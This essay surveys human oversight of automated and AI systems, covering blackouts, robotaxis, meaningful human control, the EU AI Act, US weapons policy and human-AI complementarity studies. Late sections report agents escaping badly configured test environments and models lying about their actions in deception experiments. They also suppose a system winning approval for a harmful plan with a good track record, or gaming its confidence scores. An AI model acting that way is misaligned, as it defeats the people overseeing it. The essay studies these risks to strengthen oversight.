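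The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 happened differently. A panel of 49 experts attributed it to a combination of factors, including oscillations, poor voltage control, and power stations that disconnected or rapidly cut their output. Their final report was published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators. According to pv magazine, operators switched important voltage equipment on and off by hand, which slowed their response. They also couldn't see in real time how far generators were falling short on reactive power, which grids use to hold their voltage steady.

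During one blackout, Waymo's cars waited for answers from people who had too many requests to handle. In Spain's blackout, people were manually doing a job that needed a faster response, and they lacked a measurement that would have shown their margin shrinking. Neither blackout shows whether systems in general need more or less human involvement.

### Taking over at the worst time

In both cases, people were already at work when the trouble began. Taking over from a machine without warning is harder. Frizell and Weir argue in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (2024) that automation tends to fail suddenly and in complicated situations, so the operator has to step in when she is least able to help. Besides lacking the preparation and practice that Bainbridge thought operators needed, she may have to work out which part of the system requires intervention.

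Frizell and Weir contrast an unplanned handover with one planned in advance. If engineers have certified a car to drive itself only on motorways, it can use its map to detect an approaching exit and give the driver time to prepare, or pull over if she isn't ready. Battle damage to a warship can't be predicted in this way, so they advise against designs for warships that depend on a person taking over a task the ship normally does by itself. They base this advice on general knowledge of human factors and a comparison with cars, not on trials at sea.

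The distinction between planned and unplanned handovers is also useful on land. Waymo could prepare for the edge of its service area, but a blackout knocked out traffic lights throughout it at once. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings, whose formula for fan-out counts the time machines spend waiting for attention, said the outage showed the need to regulate how companies use remote assistance.

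### Bounded autonomy

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) proposes a way to divide work between people and AI in critical infrastructure, such as power, water, transport and hospitals. It mainly covers robots and other machines that act physically. Under what it calls "bounded autonomy", a machine acts by itself only within limits that people set, and people keep authority over the most consequential decisions.

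One argument against full automation is that AI learns from past data, and a surprise may have no close precedent in that data. In unfamiliar conditions, a system may do nothing, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. This is more dangerous in infrastructure because its parts depend on one another, so a failure in electricity or communications can spread to hospitals and water supplies.

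Sharma and Pursiainen don't think an override button solves the problem. In a crisis, people's attention narrows, they make more mistakes, and they struggle with complexity. A stream of alerts from the AI can overload them further. An override also works only if people can monitor and interrupt the system and have enough time to transfer control. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend combining four arrangements and changing between them as the task and the risk change.

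| Arrangement | What people do | Where it would suit |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | Set safety limits and fallbacks in advance, but take no part in routine operation | Balancing a power grid within milliseconds |
| Human on the loop | Watch, and interrupt or take over if necessary | Steady operation and predictive maintenance |
| Human in the loop | Approve high-consequence actions before they happen | Restoring a service after a failure |
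| Human in command | Set goals, safety limits and rules for escalating a problem | Large crises with political or ethical trade-offs |

For transport, Sharma and Pursiainen recommend human-on-the-loop supervision in routine operation, and either human-in-the-loop or human-in-command supervision in emergencies. The San Francisco case suggests that the choice between those two matters a great deal. The confirmation checks put a person in the loop and produced the backlog. The decision to pause the service, and the later messages to the whole fleet, were closer to having people in command. Sharma and Pursiainen list response time and mental load among the factors to consider, but they give no method for calculating how many approvals a team can handle, or for recognising during a crisis that the arrangement should change.

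The case also doesn't test Sharma and Pursiainen's argument about surprise, which is that some crises will remain unpredictable however good AI becomes. Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights, and its cars had a workable rule for them. It hadn't expected so many cars to ask for help at the same time, but better AI might have reduced that problem by making the cars more confident.

They base their proposal on earlier research, international standards and the EU's AI Act, and report no experiment, simulation or trial in a working control room. They call for more research on combining these forms of supervision.

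### Learning from operation

An earlier proposal, *Towards a Resilience Assurance Model for Robotic Autonomous Systems* (Campean, Kabir and colleagues, 2021), focuses on the machine's information about its own condition. Campean, Kabir and colleagues observe that engineers usually establish a machine's safety before release, under assumptions that later stop being true. Sensors wear out, and software updates create new connections between parts that separate teams designed. They point out that AI components mostly deal with uncertainty about the outside world and are less good at allowing for faults in the machine itself.

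Under one proposal, a machine would issue a digital certificate for each mission, stating what it can be relied on to do in its current condition and the expected operating conditions. Suppose a family wants a driverless car to take their child to school. They need to know that it can make the trip safely today and will keep doing so all year. The car would monitor itself and its surroundings, update the certificate, warn the family if the assurance weakened, and switch to a safer mode if necessary. Engineers would use data from its trips to develop the next version.

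This could complement bounded autonomy, because people could use a weakening certificate to decide when to change how they supervise the machine. A robotaxi's certificate might, for instance, be valid only while remote staff answer within 30 seconds. It would then have lapsed as waits grew longer on the evening of the blackout, perhaps before the streets were blocked, but only if somebody had listed the staff's response time as a condition. Campean and colleagues' assurance covers only the tasks and events that designers have defined, though the researchers hope to extend the list using operating data. They too had only a concept, and left building and validating it to later work.

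Woods would start learning earlier, from surprises that people handled well. Some companies that run large websites deliberately accept small failures and review them without assigning blame, because the next failure will probably differ from the last, so staff need general skill in responding. Waymo might have learned from its smaller outages in the same way. The service coped with them, but Waymo could have reviewed how busy the remote staff had become and how much larger an outage they could manage.

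After Waymo prepared its fleet for another blackout, its cars contributed to what KQED calls a "traffic meltdown" during the city's celebrations on 4 July 2026. The mayor asked the state for new standards, including proof that driverless cars are ready for large crowds and unusual traffic. The episode suggests that companies should prepare for a general shortage of help as well as for particular causes of one. It doesn't show that the blackout fix failed, because crowds and power cuts are different problems.

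### Do looser controls make a system more resilient?

Supporters of indirect control argue that members who choose their own actions can adjust to events the supervisor didn't foresee. The herding experiments partly support this, since people did better when the robot dog chose its own path. But the experiments didn't compare how well the group recovered from a surprise under direct and indirect control. The San Francisco outage provides mixed evidence. Cars that could decide for themselves at each junction would have needed less help, yet Waymo ended the disruption with direct orders to park and return. Its later fix falls between direct and indirect control, because it gives the cars information about the outage and lets them handle the crossing themselves.

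The claim that tight limits weaken resilience has better support, but mostly from research on people. Woods argues from case studies that pressure to follow rules and plans makes workers less willing to take initiative, especially if they expect to be punished when an adaptation turns out badly. They may retreat into their own roles, or adapt in secret, which keeps others from learning about it. He still wants organisations to coordinate initiative, because without direction it can leave groups working against each other.

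It isn't clear how far this applies to machines. A threat of punishment discourages a worker, whereas a software permission just removes some of a machine's possible actions. That is a loss only if the machine would have used them well. Liu's email agent, which could end up reinstalling a whole system to find one message, would have been safer with less initiative.

A tight limit on a machine also shifts work to people. When Waymo's cars stopped to request confirmation, the limit was safe as long as staff could answer quickly, but it caused congestion when they couldn't. A company that tightens limits therefore needs to check that people have time for the extra work. The partitions between systems in the Indian proposal involve a similar trade-off, since they could stop a failure from spreading but might also prevent one system from using another's capacity.

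An experiment could separate these effects better than another accident report. Researchers could give comparable teams the same machines with tight or loose limits, then introduce faults that neither the teams nor the designers had prepared for. They would need many different faults, chosen by people with no stake in the result, because a single fault might happen to favour one arrangement.

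## Moral and legal tests of human control

A company that relies on people to approve a machine's actions can receive more requests than those people can answer, as Waymo did in San Francisco. Philosophers and lawmakers also ask whether people in this position control the machine well enough to be responsible for what it does.

The best-known test is "meaningful human control". The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapons, and within a year it was central to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, according to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025). In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, of Delft University of Technology, defined it in a way that also applies to machines other than weapons.

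### Tracking and tracing

In John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, people are responsible for an action if it came from a decision process that is their own and that responds to reasons. A driver who would have braked if a child had stepped out controls her car in this sense, but a driver having a seizure doesn't. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this theory to people and machines acting together, and set two conditions.

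The first condition is tracking, which means that the system, including the people who use it, must respond to the relevant human reasons, so that it would act differently if those reasons were different. The second is tracing, which means that the system's actions must be traceable to at least one person, among its designers or users, who understands what it can do and knows that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

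Neither condition includes steering or a stop button. Calvert (2025) explains in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* that people can have meaningful control of a system they aren't operating.

### A technician with a stop button

Suppose a hospital uses software that reads head scans at night and moves those that probably show bleeding to the front of the radiologist's queue. A technician watches the queue and can press a button to turn the software off, which returns the scans to their order of arrival. She isn't trained to read scans, and her screen shows only the patients' names in ranked order.

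One week the hospital installs a new scanner, and the software misses small bleeds in its images. Patients with these bleeds wait for hours behind people with ordinary headaches. The button works the whole time, but the technician never presses it, because the queue looks much as it did the week before.

The relevant reason for putting a patient first is that he is bleeding. The ranking responds to bleeding when the old scanner is used, but with the new one a patient with a small bleed gets the same place he would have had without the bleed, so tracking fails. The button could make up for this only if the technician would press it when the ranking went wrong, and nothing on her screen would lead her to do so.

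Tracing fails too, because it requires one person who both understands the system and is aware of being responsible for it, and nobody here meets both conditions. The technician doesn't know that the software's accuracy depends on the scanner. The software's engineers may know, but nobody has told them about the new scanner. The manager who bought the scanner may not realise that it affects the software.

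One condition can hold without the other. If the head radiologist learns of the weakness and decides to keep using the software until the supplier fixes it, tracing succeeds, because she understands the software and knows she must answer for her decision. Tracking still fails for every patient with a small bleed. The software might instead send all images from unfamiliar scanners straight to a radiologist. It would then track patients' needs better without anyone touching the button, but tracing would fail if nobody had taken responsibility for using the software.

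Tracking also leaves open whose reasons count when they conflict. In research on automated driving that Calvert reviews, Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arranged reasons on a "proximity scale". Distal reasons, such as society's norms, explain why a system adopts a strategy, while proximal ones, such as a driver's intentions, concern how the system carries it out. The scale helps sort the reasons, but by itself it doesn't settle which should prevail when a driver in a hurry wants to exceed the speed limit.

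Many critics find meaningful human control hard to apply. Liu and Xu report that the United States has criticised the concept as subjective and ambiguous, and that it has no universally accepted definition. To make it more concrete for weapons, Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini proposed if-then rules, in which the mission, the place and how the weapon works determine what a person must do. Calvert lists three policies from their work. Under "boxed autonomy", people confine the weapon within set limits. Under "denied autonomy", a person controls every critical event. Under "supervised autonomy", people watch throughout and intervene when necessary. These policies closely resemble boundary setting, approval in the loop and monitoring, respectively, so meaningful human control is better understood as a test for models of supervision than as another model.

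### Control before, during and after use

Ilse Verdiesen's Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework helps identify where human control is missing. It combines three layers with three periods: before, during and after use. The technical layer covers the machine's inputs, feedback and outputs. The socio-technical layer covers the operators, including their understanding and their motivation to act. The governance layer covers political and institutional conditions. The framework includes control as well as oversight, since people can set the limits of a machine's autonomy before it runs.

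For the hospital, the nine combinations might look like this:

| Layer | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Decide who must approve a new scanner | Check that the night shift has enough trained staff | Require the hospital to explain missed bleeds |
| Socio-technical | Learn the software's weaknesses and set suitable limits | Understand what it is doing well enough to step in | Examine its past rankings and account for them |
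| Technical | Accept images only from tested scanners | Detect images unlike those it was tested on | Record each ranking and the image behind it |

The technician's button belongs in the centre of the table, but it was useless because somebody had connected an untested scanner, a mistake that belongs in the first column. The framework is good for finding such gaps. It doesn't show how well any of the nine controls has to work, so a hospital could have a control in every cell and still miss the bleeds.

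### What an effective overseer needs

Computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers took up that problem at a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. The resulting framework, set out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that reduces the risks of using AI for a specific task. Its measure of effectiveness is whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. A hospital could meet that standard and still fail Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's test if it left unclear who was responsible for the remaining harm.

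The framework separates the task from its oversight. The task layer consists of the work, the AI system, the organisation and any people who use the system. The oversight layer has its own goals, staff and organisation, and sometimes its own technology. Oversight can operate at three levels. In real time, a radiologist might correct one report. At the systemic level, a developer might notice that accuracy has fallen over many scans and retrain the software. At the compliance level, an officer might require retraining because the hospital is breaching a regulation or contract. At each level people monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene, and they can pass problems they can't fix to others.

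To monitor well, an overseer must have relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, she needs authority, skill, a correct understanding of the situation, willingness to act and coordination with colleagues. The intervention must also be feasible and address the risk.

Suppose the hospital tries to help the technician by adding an alert for doubtful rankings. In a month with 1,000 scans, the software ranks 10 wrongly. The alert catches 9 of these but also goes off for 5% of the 990 correct rankings, or about 50, so only about 15% of alerts indicate a real mistake. The technician notices the alerts but can't interpret them because she can't read the scans. Her button isn't much use either, because it returns the whole queue to its order of arrival, which would delay the bleeding patients whom the software had ranked correctly. She would be better off with a radiologist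 she could call and had permission to wake at night.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding kinds of success. In a handover, people take over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, they identify its mistakes and decide whether to override it. In synergy, they intervene only when they should, and person and AI together do better than either would alone.

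The framework was turned into a template and applied to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Applying it to hiring revealed that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other. This suggests that the template can expose a gap in oversight on paper, but the exercise didn't measure whether using it reduces harm.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

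The EU's AI Act puts similar requirements into law for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Gaube and colleagues describe the human oversight in Article 14 as a way to reduce risks that technical safeguards can't eliminate. Providers, the companies that develop these systems or market them as their own, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person assigned to this must be able to:

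- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and failures;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a button or similar procedure.

The technician can do the last of these but not the first or third, so her button alone wouldn't satisfy Article 14. Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

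Article 14 mainly adopts the model of watching and intervening. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, it also requires at least two qualified people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control. For most other systems, the law relies on people noticing mistakes while the machine runs, and the experiments on monitoring give good reason to doubt that they will. An overseer can know about automation bias and still be subject to it. Gaube and colleagues add that compliance is difficult to test because the legal criteria are hard to turn into something measurable.

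Providers don't have to comply with the high-risk duties yet. These were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them through amendments that entered into force on 27 July. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

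### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. In the United States, the main policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

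"Appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The US government explained in 2018 that the right level of human judgment can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions within one weapon. Judgment covers decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A commander can make these before launching it, so judgment doesn't have to mean manual control.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the directive classifies weapons mainly by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. A person can halt an attack by a supervised weapon. Once activated, a fully autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action. The directive doesn't ban fully autonomous weapons, but it generally requires senior officials to approve them before development and again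 before deployment.

Suppose a commander sends out a weapon that nobody can recall, to search an area five kilometres across for half an hour and attack any enemy radar it finds. Her decision might still show appropriate judgment if she had good reason to think the area was free of civilians. The directive requires the weapon to stay within the time and area she intended, and to break off the attack or obtain further input if it cannot. The directive also requires realistic testing, training, and controls that trained operators can readily understand.

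This is closer to planning and boundary setting than to Article 14's model. Under a rule like Article 14, the fact that nobody could stop the weapon would count against it. Whether the weapon met the tracking condition would also depend on whether it held its fire if a school bus stopped beside the radar.

The directive may soon change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update it and ordered annual reviews. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate*, an opinion piece from the week of the deadline, argued that better definitions wouldn't be enough to secure human control. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still current.

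Americans disagree about what the update should do. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, thinks the existing definitions need updating but not replacing. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it would reduce the risks if a revision sped up deployment, shortened testing or curtailed the judgment of commanders and operators. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

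Military doctrine may be moving from human approval towards human monitoring. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes targeting principles that the Pentagon revised in April. The principles describe a possible change from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements are compatible, since the official was describing current practice and the principles concern a possible future.

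### Responsibility without power

A legal requirement for a human overseer can leave that person answerable for a failure they had no power to prevent. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and an overseer can absorb blame that should go to the machine's designers or the organisation that chose it. Gaube and colleagues accept that this happens and warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control.

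If a patient died while waiting, the hospital could truthfully say that the technician was on duty, that her job included monitoring the software, and that the button worked.

On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, she has a defence because she doesn't understand the software, and tracing leads only to people who do. But the hospital could easily weaken that defence by giving her an hour's training on the software's weaknesses and having her sign a form accepting responsibility. She would then understand the software and know her role, but would still see only a ranked list. Calvert's wording of the tracing condition would still exclude her, because it requires a person who is able to exert control. If tracing requires only understanding and responsibility, she might satisfy it, and only the failure of tracking would show that she lacked control.

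Liu and Xu argue that accountability is clearer when people can prove they met reasonable duties of control at the critical stages. That could protect the technician, but only if she had duties she could carry out.

Verdiesen's framework directs attention to the people who made earlier decisions, such as approving the scanner and putting an untrained person in charge of the queue. This seems fairer to the technician, but when responsibility is spread among many people, each can blame someone else, like the two overseers in the hiring case.

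The AI Act places duties on providers and on the organisations that use their systems, which makes it harder for either to rely on an employee as the only safeguard, but an employer can still blame the employee. A Department of Defense directive on weapons requires appropriate care from those who authorise or direct their use as well as those who operate them, so responsibility extends up the chain of command. Human Rights Watch (2023) nevertheless called the directive an inadequate response to concerns about accountability and other risks.

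Gaube and colleagues want better methods for evaluating whether oversight works. The hospital could start by adding test scans with known ranking errors to the queue on a few nights and counting how many the technicians catch in the time they have. If they catch almost none, the hospital should stop counting the button as a safeguard. Whoever decides to keep relying on it should be held responsible for the patients it fails to protect.

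## Supervising systems more capable than their supervisors

The hospital could have fixed much of its problem by replacing the technician with a radiologist, who would have recognised a wrong ranking. That remedy fails once a machine does the task better than anyone available to check it. Some writers think people could stay in charge, as they do with many machines that outperform them today. Others doubt that people could supervise a machine whose work they can't follow, or one that can plan ways to evade their control.

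### Power instead of intelligence

In 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet. They argue that it may transform society, but over decades, and that people can keep control of it without a technical breakthrough.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on separating intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same bodies as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools and more knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely, but they argue that a capable system threatens human control only if it also acquires power. People can therefore either limit the power that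 capable systems acquire or work on "alignment", which means trying to make a system act as its developers or users intend. People who fear superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities across the board, tend to think limiting power is hopeless and concentrate on alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor concentrate on limiting power instead.

They also think comparing AI with a person working alone is misleading, because people can use AI too. A crane can lift more than its driver, but a driver using the crane can lift just as much as the crane. Chess is an exception, since a player can hardly do better than copy the computer's moves. They expect such exceptions to be rare and mostly limited to tasks that depend on speed. For those tasks, such as parts of controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can build narrow automatic tools while people control the system as a whole.

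Critics object that this comparison settles the matter by definition, since any improvement in AI also improves the person who has it. A supervisor needs to know what the person still adds. In chess, teams of people and computers beat computers alone for some years, until the person stopped making a difference. Programs have also overtaken people at predicting the shapes of proteins, where human slowness was not the only obstacle. These examples are too narrow to show that the same will happen in running a hospital, but they show that a machine can surpass its supervisor in more than speed.

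Narayanan and Kapoor make two predictions that could prove them wrong. They expect that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The second matters a great deal for supervision, because a reviewer is little protection against a system that can persuade her to approve anything. Critics say that language models already forecast better than typical members of the public and are catching up with the best human forecasters. That would weaken the first prediction but not refute it, since it concerns trained people, especially teams of them. The second is harder to test ethically. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think it's enough for AI to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity anyway.

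### More work controlling machines

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose requiring a person to approve every action. They expect that the person would end up approving actions without checking them, or that the arrangement would lose out to a cheaper, less safe one. They prefer methods already common in engineering and computer security, including audits, limited permissions, automatic stops and actions that people can undo. A simpler, more reliable AI system might also monitor a more capable one.

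"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that as machines take over more tasks, a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI and specifying what it should do. Factory work changed in a similar way, from making things by hand to running and monitoring the machines that make them. The comparison makes the prediction plausible, but it doesn't show how many people the new work would employ or whether they would be good at it. The operators Bainbridge described also did this kind of work, and automation had made it harder for them to do well.

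The essay relies on companies to test AI in less important settings before using it in more important ones, but one of its own examples shows how this can go wrong. Epic, a health software company, developed a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the tool to explain why hospitals and similar organisations adopt complex AI slowly. But hospitals were using it before anyone discovered the fault, so slow adoption doesn't guarantee that adequate testing comes first.

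### Leaving the large decisions to people

In Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that organisations can give routine tasks to AI agents and keep strategic decisions for people, using the same methods they use to supervise employees.

When Lee tried Claude Code, it asked permission before running commands that might do harm. He often didn't understand what a command was for, soon grew tired of approving them, and gave it blanket permission for many common ones. He was more impressed by a safeguard that limited the agent to the files in its working directory. Some other agents run on separate virtual machines, so the user can let one finish and delete it if the result is poor. Limits like these can be tighter for an agent than for an employee, who does many jobs in a week and needs access for all of them. An organisation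 can start a new copy of the agent for each task and give it only the access that task requires.

For important decisions, Lee expects organisations to keep their practice of having others review a written proposal before anyone carries it out. If an AI agent drafted the blueprint for a factory, the company's head might realise on seeing it that she had forgotten to mention one of her aims. Local officials and contractors might know things that nobody had told the agent. These people are worth consulting even if the agent is a better engineer than any of them, because they supply facts and preferences it doesn't have.

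### Competition

In a 2024 paper that Lee quotes, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton warned that companies, governments and armies might have to cut back on human checks or lose to rivals who did. Lee replies that banks and hospitals could already work faster with less review, but choose not to because a serious mistake would harm them more than slower work does. He adds that carrying out a plan usually takes far longer than reviewing it.

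This second reply depends on the task. A month of review adds less than 6% to the schedule for a factory that takes 18 months to build, but an hour of review makes a software update take 13 times as long if an agent can write and install it in 5 minutes. Pressure to remove people from review should therefore be greatest in work done entirely on computers, such as defending a network against an attack.

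Lee thinks it implausible that companies will abandon human review altogether, but competition could weaken it through the gradual drift that Rasmussen described.

Narayanan and Kapoor regard races to cut corners on safety as an old problem that regulation has solved in many industries. They argue that carelessness has hurt the business of self-driving car companies. Cruise lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo. They concede that social media went differently, because it is much harder to trace a social harm to a recommendation algorithm than a crash to a car. Their argument is therefore most convincing where people can see a failure and identify who caused it. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, though armies may have the strongest reasons to act before a rival does.

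### Reviewing what one doesn't understand

Suppose the clinic's developer asks an agent to repair a security flaw, and the agent rewrites encryption software that she can't follow. She can still judge whether the clinic needs the change, whether it affects patients and whether she can reverse it, but not whether the encryption is sound. Lee expects people in her position to demand explanations they can understand. They probably will, but she may not be able to tell when a clear explanation is wrong.

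She could ask a specialist who understands the method. If there isn't one, she has to rely on the agent's record or on another AI system. But a reader of Lee's article pointed out that a system might win approval for a harmful plan by first producing a long series of very good ones. An honest system would build up the same record, so she couldn't tell the two apart from the record alone.

### Machines that can plan around people

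Unlike a crane, an agent may find a way around its limits. Lee wrote that a user who has set up an isolated environment doesn't need to watch the agent closely. The same reader objected that isolation works only if the system can't break out of it. In the 2026 tests, agents got out of badly configured environments, which counts against Lee's advice.

These agents were still being tested when the same failures occurred, so a company's trials can affect outsiders before it has decided to trust a system with anything. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's premise that the risks of AI will come mainly from its use in the world, and much less from its development.

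Rapid progress during 2026 is weaker evidence, because Narayanan and Kapoor already expect capabilities to grow. Long time horizons also don't show that companies have stopped checking agents' work. OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the research tasks that take people two to four hours, which is a strong reason to keep people reviewing their work.

Deception is a more direct challenge. Lee describes experiments in which Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, gave models one goal in the developer's instructions and a conflicting one in the user's. The models sometimes lied about what they were doing. Lee accepts the results but notes that the situations were contrived, and that organisations have long experience with people who pursue their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. They point out that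 developers can examine a model's internal workings, which an employer can't do with an employee.

That is a real advantage, but the comparison with employees has a weakness. Organisations control dishonest staff partly by having honest staff check their work. If copies of one model both do the work and review it, they may share a flaw, like the survey drones that ran the same software. Neither essay shows that existing checks would work against a system better at planning than the people who designed them. Lee says he doesn't really believe in superintelligence, and much of his confidence depends on that.

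### Resilience as policy

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can identify AI's risks in advance, so they want governments to concentrate on resilience, a term they use broadly to mean the capacity to limit harm when something unexpected happens. Their measures, which would be useful however capable AI becomes, include accident reporting, whistleblower protection, early warning systems and better defences against cyberattacks.

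They oppose "nonproliferation", meaning policies that confine powerful AI to a few organisations, because a weakness in one widely used model would then affect everyone who relied on it. They would encourage competition and the open release of models. They acknowledge that this might make a superintelligent system harder to control, and recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course. But they also say that governments should prefer policies that do no harm if their assumptions are wrong. Open release doesn't clearly meet that standard, because nobody can withdraw a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

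### Combining human and AI judgement

Another approach accepts that AI may judge some things better than people on average, and looks for the cases where people are still right and the AI is wrong. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this approach on fact-checking at Google DeepMind. People and an AI system, both able to search the web, judged whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model was accurate. The AI judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of verdicts that matched the most common one.

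The AI was right 87.7% of the time, individual people 75.1%, and human majority votes 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using the human majority's verdict on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, which is about 30 more correct verdicts than the AI alone gave. The 89.3% may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold from those that worked best on the same sentences.

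They then gave people different kinds of help with the difficult sentences. When people saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better if the AI was right and worse if it was wrong. Showing only the search results and quotations the AI had selected worked better. People's accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right, and did not fall where it was wrong. Majority votes with this help raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%.

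The benefit didn't last. In a later round, when people from the same pool had more practice, individuals working without help were right 82.7% of the time. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's full output with its confidence made people less accurate. A supervisor who adopts such a tool would therefore need to keep testing whether it still helps.

Two follow-up projects, also led by Rishub Jain, tried a wider range of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) included difficult science questions, long documents and spotting deception. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) focused on tasks that resemble oversight, such as recognising an agent's unsafe plan. The human figures in the table are for groups, not individuals.

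| Study | Items | AI alone | People alone | Combined, without AI help for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% | 89.3% |
| Xu and colleagues | 952 | 68.9% | 49.9% | 69.3% |
| Shi and colleagues | 3,957 | 65.3% | 62.5% | Little or no gain on average |

In the study by Shi and colleagues, people and AI made different mistakes. People were right and the AI wrong on 12.7% of items, so always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have given 78% accuracy. Human and AI errors were also less correlated (0.41) than the errors of two AI models (0.60). This supports having a person check an AI system's work, rather than relying only on another AI system. But Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which AI was right less than 70% of the time, so there may be fewer mistakes for people to correct on other tasks.

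It is hard to know when to choose the human answer. Xu and colleagues found that their AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence couldn't be used to tell which items needed a person. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and sources of answers, including answers from people who had AI help. Even with the best selection rule for each combination, picked in hindsight, the result averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sources alone.

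Help from AI also tended to remove the differences between people and the AI that made people useful. On questions the AI got wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time when working alone and 20.6% of the time when they saw up to three possible answers from the AI. The researchers caution that comparing these separate conditions does not establish that the help caused the drop. Still, people who tend to agree with an AI system are poor protection against its mistakes, even if their overall accuracy improves.

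None of these experiments tested supervision of a system trying to avoid correction. If such a system could influence its own confidence score, it could give a high score to anything it was trying to hide, and no person would see it. The raters were recruited online, so specialists might do better.

Jain and others have since left Google DeepMind to continue the work at a nonprofit with an initial grant of $11 million, according to Sampura Research's *Human-AI Complementarity for Alignment*. A commenter there objected that better methods of judging AI's work would also help companies make AI more capable, so the methods might not favour safety. That doubt about the overall benefit is reasonable, but it doesn't make the methods less useful to a supervisor.

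In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a forum discussion of the proposal, Bridgers argued that people would still have a role even if AI judged facts better than they did. An AI system might draft the principles it should follow, but the people those principles are meant to represent would have to say whether the draft was right. A critic replied to Bridgers, Jain and colleagues that a committee of reviewers is a physical system, so an AI could predict its decisions. But such an AI could also predict which bad proposals the committee would accept, and correctly predicting that people would consent is different from asking them.

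### Expecting good behaviour without full control

*Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) argues that nobody will completely control an artificial agent with general intelligence, and that the most we can expect is behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. The term is modelled on "bounded rationality", the idea that people with limited time and knowledge settle for decisions that are good enough. Despite the similar name, bounded alignment differs from setting boundary conditions, because it limits what people should expect and doesn't restrict the machine.

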